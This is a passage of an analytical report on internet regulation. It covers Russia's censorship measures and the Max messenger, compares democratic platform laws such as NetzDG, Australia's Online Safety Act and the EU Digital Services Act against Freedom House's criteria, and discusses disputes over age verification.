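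Such pressure works only on a company that wants to stay. Unlike China with its Great Firewall, Russia until recently left many Western platforms accessible and relied on internet providers to do the blocking (FREE Policy Briefs, 2026). After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government began removing the platforms themselves. It blocked Facebook and Instagram within days, slowed YouTube until it was practically unusable in the summer of 2024, and banned Telegram nationwide on 10 April 2026 (Peterstam, *The Slow Death of the Russian Internet*, 2026).

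Roskomnadzor had tried to block Telegram in 2018 and failed badly. It blacklisted millions of internet addresses, which disrupted ticket bookings and even government websites while Telegram kept working. Since then, under a 2019 law, the state has had filtering equipment installed at every internet provider. Mediazona's *Behind the curtain. A comprehensive guide to Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) explains that Roskomnadzor alone controls these devices, which recognise a messenger by its traffic pattern and can slow or block it.

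The state's replacement is Max, a messenger launched in March 2025 by VK, a social media company whose owners have close ties to the government. Since September 2025 sellers have had to preinstall it on every new phone and tablet. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that schools and universities had to move their communications to Max, and that some users could not enter the state services portal without it. By February 2026 Max had 77.5 million monthly users, compared with 95.7 million for Telegram and 80.3 million for WhatsApp. The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026) reports that the major mobile carriers agreed in July to stop charging for the data Max uses. The Russian state, which had accused Google of abusing its dominance five years earlier, was using preinstallation, free data and the removal of rivals to make VK dominant.

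Max also makes a traceability rule unnecessary. For InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026), researchers captured the Android app's traffic just before encryption. They found no end-to-end encryption, so VK's servers can read every message. VK can also switch functions such as VPN detection on or off for a single account without the user noticing. The researchers collected no evidence that VK or the state had used these capabilities against anyone. In *State control over the internet and digital platforms*, by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), an anonymous Russian human rights lawyer said that law enforcement has access to all Russian-run social media, including Max.

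Even people close to power distrust the app. Mediazona cites reports that officials bought separate phones just for Max, and it confirmed that military units in Ukraine were told not to use the app because it was not secure enough.

### The register and the shutdown law

In September 2025 the government introduced a "register of socially significant services", a list of sites that should keep working when the authorities cut mobile internet. The list began with 57 sites, including a state news agency, major banks, online marketplaces, VK and Max. Peterstam says it isn't clear how companies get on the list, but they must all be registered in Russia, keep their infrastructure there and share user information with the state.

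During a shutdown, a listed shop can take orders when an unlisted competitor can't, so the state can use the list to put pressure on a company without fining it or taking it to court. Mediazona reports that in February 2026 the Federal Security Service (FSB) wanted several large banks to install interception equipment, and that those that failed to do so were left off the list. In late March the digital development minister gave more than twenty internet companies until 15 April to block customers who use VPNs, or risk losing their places. According to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the research group RKS Global soon found many mainstream Russian services checking users for signs of a VPN.

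The threat depends on shutdowns being likely, and a law that President Putin signed on 20 February 2026 made them easier to order. Meduza's *Russia's parliament passes law allowing FSB to order communications blocked* (2026) reports that the original bill provided for "requests" from the FSB in response to emerging security threats, while the final text changed these to "demands" and dropped the mention of security threats. The president alone sets the conditions and need not give a reason. The FSB needs no court order. RFE/RL's *Putin Signs New Measure Tightening FSB Control Over Russian Internet* reports that providers are not liable for the outages. Thirteen members of the lower house voted against the bill, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

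Officials justify the shutdowns as a defense against Ukrainian drones, some of which do navigate using Russian mobile data. That can explain some outages near the front, but not why parliament removed the security condition. The governor of Belgorod, a region bordering Ukraine, warned that outages could lead to deaths because air-raid alerts depend on the internet. In March, central Moscow lost mobile internet for 19 days. The newspaper Kommersant estimated that one five-day shutdown cost the city $36 million to $65 million. Around the Victory Day holiday in May, people reported that even listed sites were unreachable.

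Russia has since used the need to keep approved services running as a reason to take control of private infrastructure. Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Yandex, Sber and VK in October 2026. Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) reports that on 2 November Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for the state. The same decree lets a government commission authorize the use of data centres abroad, with the FSB's consent. Meduza's *Russian data center operators to be required to disconnect 'non-priority clients'* (2026) describes the ministry's plan for carrying out the decree. Operators would have 24 hours to make room for a listed service, if necessary by disconnecting other customers, who could not hold them liable. The state could impose temporary management on an operator that failed to keep the reserve.

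## What separates rights-respecting from authoritarian regulation, and does the line hold?

Democracies use many of the same tools as Turkey and Russia. Germany has threatened platforms with large fines for slow removals, an Australian official can order platforms to take down a post within a day, and the EU requires foreign platforms to keep a legal representative in the bloc. If these laws differ in kind from authoritarian ones, the difference must lie in the safeguards around them.

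Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2021), published with the essay, set out what those safeguards should be:

- Courts decide whether content is illegal, not companies or government agencies.
- Platforms keep safe harbour for most of what their users post.
- Duties vary with a company's size and type of service.
- Companies disclose how they moderate and recommend content, target advertising and use data.
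- Users whose posts a platform removes get notice, redress and an appeal.
- Independent bodies with enough resources oversee the law and audit compliance.
- Governments do not require back doors into encryption, or reduce the legal protection of services that offer it.

Freedom House doesn't say which of these criteria matter most, or how to classify a law that meets five and fails two. Two readers could therefore agree on every fact about a law and still disagree about whether it is rights-respecting or authoritarian.

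The demand for a court ruling is the hardest to meet. Shahbaz and Funk speak well of a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Consumer Transparency Act, that would have given platforms four days to remove content after a court found it illegal. Congress never passed it. Courts could hardly rule on every fraudulent advertisement or abusive image before platforms act. Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2025) reserve only "final decisions" for the judiciary, which seems to let platforms act first as long as a court can correct them.

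### How three democratic laws measure up

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018. Platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Fines could reach €50 million. Shahbaz and Funk object that the law required removal without a prior court ruling and made platforms have a local legal presence. In its favour, the law covered only listed criminal offences, which are much more definite than "disturbing public order", and it imposed fines for systematic failures, not for a single wrong decision.

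Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021 lets a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, order content removed. Shahbaz and Funk criticized its vague definitions, the lack of accountability for the commissioner's decisions and the few chances users have to respond to complaints. They expected the law to hurt sex workers, LGBT+ people and artists in particular.

A later case supports part of this criticism. In 2024 the commissioner ordered X to remove a post in which a Canadian campaigner attacked an Australian transgender activist. A tribunal overturned the order in July 2025 because the post did not meet the legal definition of cyber abuse. The commissioner had therefore applied the definition too broadly, though against a different kind of speaker from those Shahbaz and Funk had in mind. The tribunal was able to hold the commissioner to account, but the correction took more than a year.

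The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) was still a draft in 2021. Shahbaz and Funk hoped that EU regulation could become a "third way" between Chinese control and American laissez-faire. The final Act, adopted in 2022, keeps safe harbour, bans general monitoring duties and leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws. A platform that removes a post must explain why and consider a complaint from the user, who can then turn to an outside dispute body or a court. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to children, and pay for independent audits.

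| | NetzDG | Online Safety Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision on a post | Platform | Commissioner | Usually the platform |
| Time to remove | 24 hours or 7 days | 24 hours | No fixed limit |
| Ways to contest removal | Appeal to platform, added in 2021 | Tribunal | Platform, dispute body, court |
| Main enforcer | Federal Office of Justice | Commissioner | European Commission for the largest platforms |

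The DSA comes closest to the criteria but falls short on two of them. Anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, and a platform that ignores a well-founded notice can lose its safe harbour. Shahbaz and Funk trace this system to a 1998 US copyright law, under which politicians have used copyright complaints to remove unfavourable content. However, the final DSA requires platforms to temporarily stop processing notices from people who often send baseless ones.

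The other weakness is oversight. National regulators under the DSA must be independent, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest platforms. The Commission also proposes laws and negotiates trade deals, so it can have political reasons to be tough or lenient with an American company. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

### Competition without control

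Shahbaz and Funk have fewer reservations about the DSA's companion law, the Digital Markets Act, which they call a sweeping attempt at clear, consistent and rights-respecting rules. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses can hardly avoid. They say the draft barred gatekeepers from ranking their own products above competitors' or preinstalling their own apps, and let users move their data to another service. The final law allows preinstallation if users can uninstall most of the apps. It also requires large messaging services to interoperate with smaller ones that request it, while keeping end-to-end encryption.

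These rules give users more power by letting them leave a platform. The state can fine companies but gains no access to messages and no control over posts, which is the main difference from China's treatment of Alibaba.

Competition rules in democracies can still be badly designed. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of February 2021 made platforms negotiate payments to news publishers. Shahbaz and Funk complain that the code favoured old, large outlets over new and local ones, did not require publishers to spend the money on journalism, and obliged platforms to share user data with them. Facebook responded by blocking news in Australia for a week, which also cut people off from health information and community groups.

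### Who sees the algorithm, and what must it promote?

Recommendation systems are a good test of the criteria because the EU and China regulate them in similar words. Both laws require companies to explain to users the basics of how their recommendations work and to let them turn personalization off. China's rules came into force in March 2022, after the Freedom House essay.

The Chinese rules give users more choice than the DSA in some ways. They let users switch off personalized recommendations on any service that uses them, while the DSA guarantees an option without profiling only on the largest platforms. Chinese users can also delete the labels an algorithm has attached to them. Other provisions ban algorithms that encourage addiction or unfairly charge customers different prices, and require delivery companies to protect their workers' pay and rest.

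The laws differ more in who besides the regulator gets the information. In China, services able to influence public opinion or mobilize people must register their algorithms with the internet regulator and submit a self-assessment, but the public sees only a short description. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must publish their risk assessments and audit reports, and give data to independent researchers as well as regulators. Outsiders can therefore check the company and, to some extent, the regulator.

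The Chinese rules also specify what algorithms should promote. Companies must uphold "mainstream value orientations", spread "positive energy" and display suitable content prominently on home pages and lists of trending topics. The DSA has no official list of views to promote, though critics worry that its duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" is vague.

In November 2026 the Commission used the DSA against TikTok's recommendation system itself. It preliminarily found that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the "For You" feed supplies, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but investigators found that it had not analysed them properly or put suitable safeguards in place. TikTok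 called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

European officials said that their enforcement action against TikTok was, to their knowledge, the first of its kind in the world. That is true only on a narrow definition, since Chinese regulators ran a campaign in late 2024 against feeds that trap users in "information cocoons". But the EU procedure gives TikTok more protection, because the company can see the evidence and reply before the Commission decides, and can then challenge the decision in court.

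### When repressive governments copy democratic laws

A law that satisfies the criteria at home can still do harm abroad. Shahbaz and Funk say that authoritarian and backsliding governments copied the original NetzDG and used their versions to force platforms to remove LGBT+ content and investigative journalism. Governments have also cited the EU's data protection law to justify restrictions on sending data abroad and vague exemptions for state surveillance.

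The fullest evidence on NetzDG comes from Justitia, a Danish think tank. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2019), by Jacob Mchangama and Joelle Fiss, identified 13 countries that had adopted or proposed similar laws. Freedom House rated five of them Not Free, five Partly Free and three Free. A 2020 sequel raised the total to 25.

These counts show that other laws resemble Germany's NetzDG, but they don't prove that it influenced them. Some governments cited the German law, as Turkey's ruling party did when defending its own in 2020. But Russia was blocking websites years before NetzDG existed, and a government that wants to censor can come up with a removal deadline on its own. Germany's example probably mattered more as an excuse, because it made European criticism easier to dismiss.

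The imitators could also copy the deadlines, fines and local representative without the independent courts that restrained their use in Germany. A democracy can reduce this risk by writing safeguards into the law itself, but a foreign government can leave them out. The DSA may be less useful for a repressive government to copy, since much of it consists of audits, appeals and public reports. Such a government would most want the duty to reduce risks to civic discourse.

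### Does the line follow the law or the regime?

Perhaps Freedom House approves of laws in democracies and condemns the same laws elsewhere. India's IT Rules require platforms to give users reasons for their decisions and a way to appeal, as the EU's Digital Services Act does, and Turkey's law has courts impose fines. On paper, both the Indian and Turkish laws meet some of Freedom House's criteria for rights-respecting regulation.

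The essay's judgements don't closely follow regime type. Shahbaz and Funk criticize Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom, whose draft online safety law did not clearly define "harmful" content. They praise Ecuador, which was only Partly Free, and give China some credit for limiting companies' use of personal data. In Freedom House's *Regulating Big Tech*, a collection of comments from the study's country researchers, Yenn Lee warns that laws in South Korea, a democracy, compel private companies to censor content.

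But the regime does matter, because whether a law meets the criteria depends on it. Leaving decisions to courts is a safeguard only if judges can rule against the government, and an oversight body is independent only if ministers can't dismiss its members for an unwelcome decision. Shahbaz and Funk accept that similar laws can reduce harm in a robust democracy and serve as tools of censorship elsewhere.

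The label "rights-respecting" therefore describes a law together with the institutions that apply it, so a law can become authoritarian without any change to its text if a new government takes control of the courts or the regulator. Legislators in a democracy should ask what the politicians they trust least could do with the powers they are creating. By that standard, Australia's 24-hour removal orders are riskier than the DSA's disclosure duties, even though Australia has independent courts.

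### Is the Digital Services Act censorship?

Since 2025 senior US politicians have put the EU on the authoritarian side of the line. In July 2025 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, which argues that the DSA can penalize a platform for lawful speech because the duty to reduce systemic risks extends to misinformation and civic discourse. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The majority also says that European pressure changes what Americans can post, because platforms usually have one set of rules for all countries.

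The committee's evidence includes a Commission workshop from May 2025. In one exercise, a user posted a picture of a woman in a hijab with the caption "Terrorist in disguise" and added comments such as "We need to take back our country". The workshop material classed this as illegal hate speech. The committee stressed the comment about taking back the country, which is ordinary political rhetoric, but the exercise presented it together with the captioned picture.

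A stronger example is a public letter that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, sent to Elon Musk in August 2024. It reminded Musk of his duties under the Act shortly before he interviewed Donald Trump on X. The Commission said it had not approved the letter, but a senior official had still mentioned penalties in connection with a political interview before it took place. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States.

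The Commission replies that the DSA does not define illegal speech or require platforms to remove lawful content. It adds that platforms make more than 99 percent of moderation decisions under their own rules, and that orders from authorities account for a tiny share. This doesn't fully address the committee's complaint that regulators influence those rules. Neither side has shown how much content platforms remove because of the DSA.

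The enforcement record is better evidence. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, lists three violations:

- Any user could buy the blue checkmark that denoted a certified account, without X verifying who they were.
- The public archive of advertisements contained errors and was hard for researchers to use.
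- X obstructed researchers' access to public data.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on American platforms and the American people. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed it in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025). Correcting the three violations did not require X to remove anyone's opinion, and two of them concern the kind of openness Freedom House recommends. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the archive and researcher access, as Chapman (2026) reports in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*.

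The next two fines went to marketplaces. Temu was fined €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. AliExpress was fined for failing to deal with the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products, and called the decision disproportionate. Both companies have Chinese roots, so the largest penalties so far have not gone to American firms.

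On 3 December 2026 the European Commission secured binding commitments from Meta that will give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions, as Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reports. This counts against the view that the Digital Services Act is a censorship law, although the commitments also make it easier to report posts. The same day, the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had been seen billions of times in the EU, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

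The TikTok case gives the American argument more support. The Commission wants TikTok to change how it shows videos about sadness or body image, which are lawful. The complaint is about endless repetition, and users could still post and search for the videos. But a regulator that can call a feed harmful for its effect on mood might one day say the same about its effect on politics. None of the three fines has been for political effects.

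Other critics think the Commission does too little. Chapman doubts that fines alone will change companies' behaviour and notes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, takes in $1.3 billion a day. All three DSA fines combined total less than that. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, looks at X's chatbot Grok, which let users undress people in photographs, including children. At least 23,000 sexualized images of children appeared on X in late 2025 and early 2026. She asks what anyone can expect of regulators in more contested cases if they can't enforce the Act over plainly illegal material.

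### Age checks

"The Global Drive to Control Big Tech" did not analyze laws that keep children off social media. By 2026, policymakers in 10 of the 38 countries Freedom House covered had proposed, passed or implemented age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content. A platform can't identify the children without checking adults too. It may ask for a face scan or an identity document, or estimate age from data it already holds.

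Freedom House advised governments in 2025 not to require age checks, because they often harm privacy and security. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord disclosed a breach at a contractor that handled appeals about users' ages, which may have exposed 70,000 photos of identity documents, according to *Freedom on the Net 2026*. Freedom House says governments that require checks anyway should minimize the data collected and limit what companies pass on to third parties and state agencies. It prefers private accounts by default for children, and recommendation systems that show them less harmful content.

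Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, the first in the world, took effect in December 2025. According to Techdirt's *age verification* page, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Reddit has challenged the law in court. Officials say that platforms deleted about 5 million accounts, but surveys suggest that many teenagers get around the ban, as Hendrix notes. The law goes against Freedom House's advice, but it forbids platforms to make government ID the only way to prove age.

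France's parliament passed a social media ban for under-15s in July 2026, and the Constitutional Council struck down its central provision on 14 August. Cirhigiri and Witting (2026), in *France's Constitutional Council Ruling Tests the Limits of Social Media Bans*, explain that the court accepted the aim of protecting children but found a blanket ban disproportionate because it ignored differences between services and between children. The law also lacked adequate safeguards for age checks, which adults might have had to pass too.

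Turkey's parliament passed its own social media ban for under-15s in April 2026. Users could prove their age only through e-Devlet, the state's online identity portal, which would in effect link every social media account to a real name. Freedom House's *Turkey* (2026) reports that platforms that don't install the checks face heavy fines and bandwidth cuts. At the launch of the 2026 edition, Vesteinsson pointed out that Turkish authorities routinely arrest and imprison people for what they say online, particularly about President Erdoğan. Parents in Turkey may well want the ban for the same reasons as parents in Australia, but in Turkey it would also help the police find out who wrote an anonymous post.

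China's child protection rules extend beyond safety. Its 2021 limits allow minors to play video games for one hour a day, only on Fridays, weekends and holidays, and companies enforce them by checking players' real identities. Rules on protecting minors online, in force since 2024, address bullying and addiction but also encourage content that promotes "core socialist values". Hendrix and Jahangir report that Freedom House names China and Turkey in warning that identification requirements can help repressive governments record what people do online.
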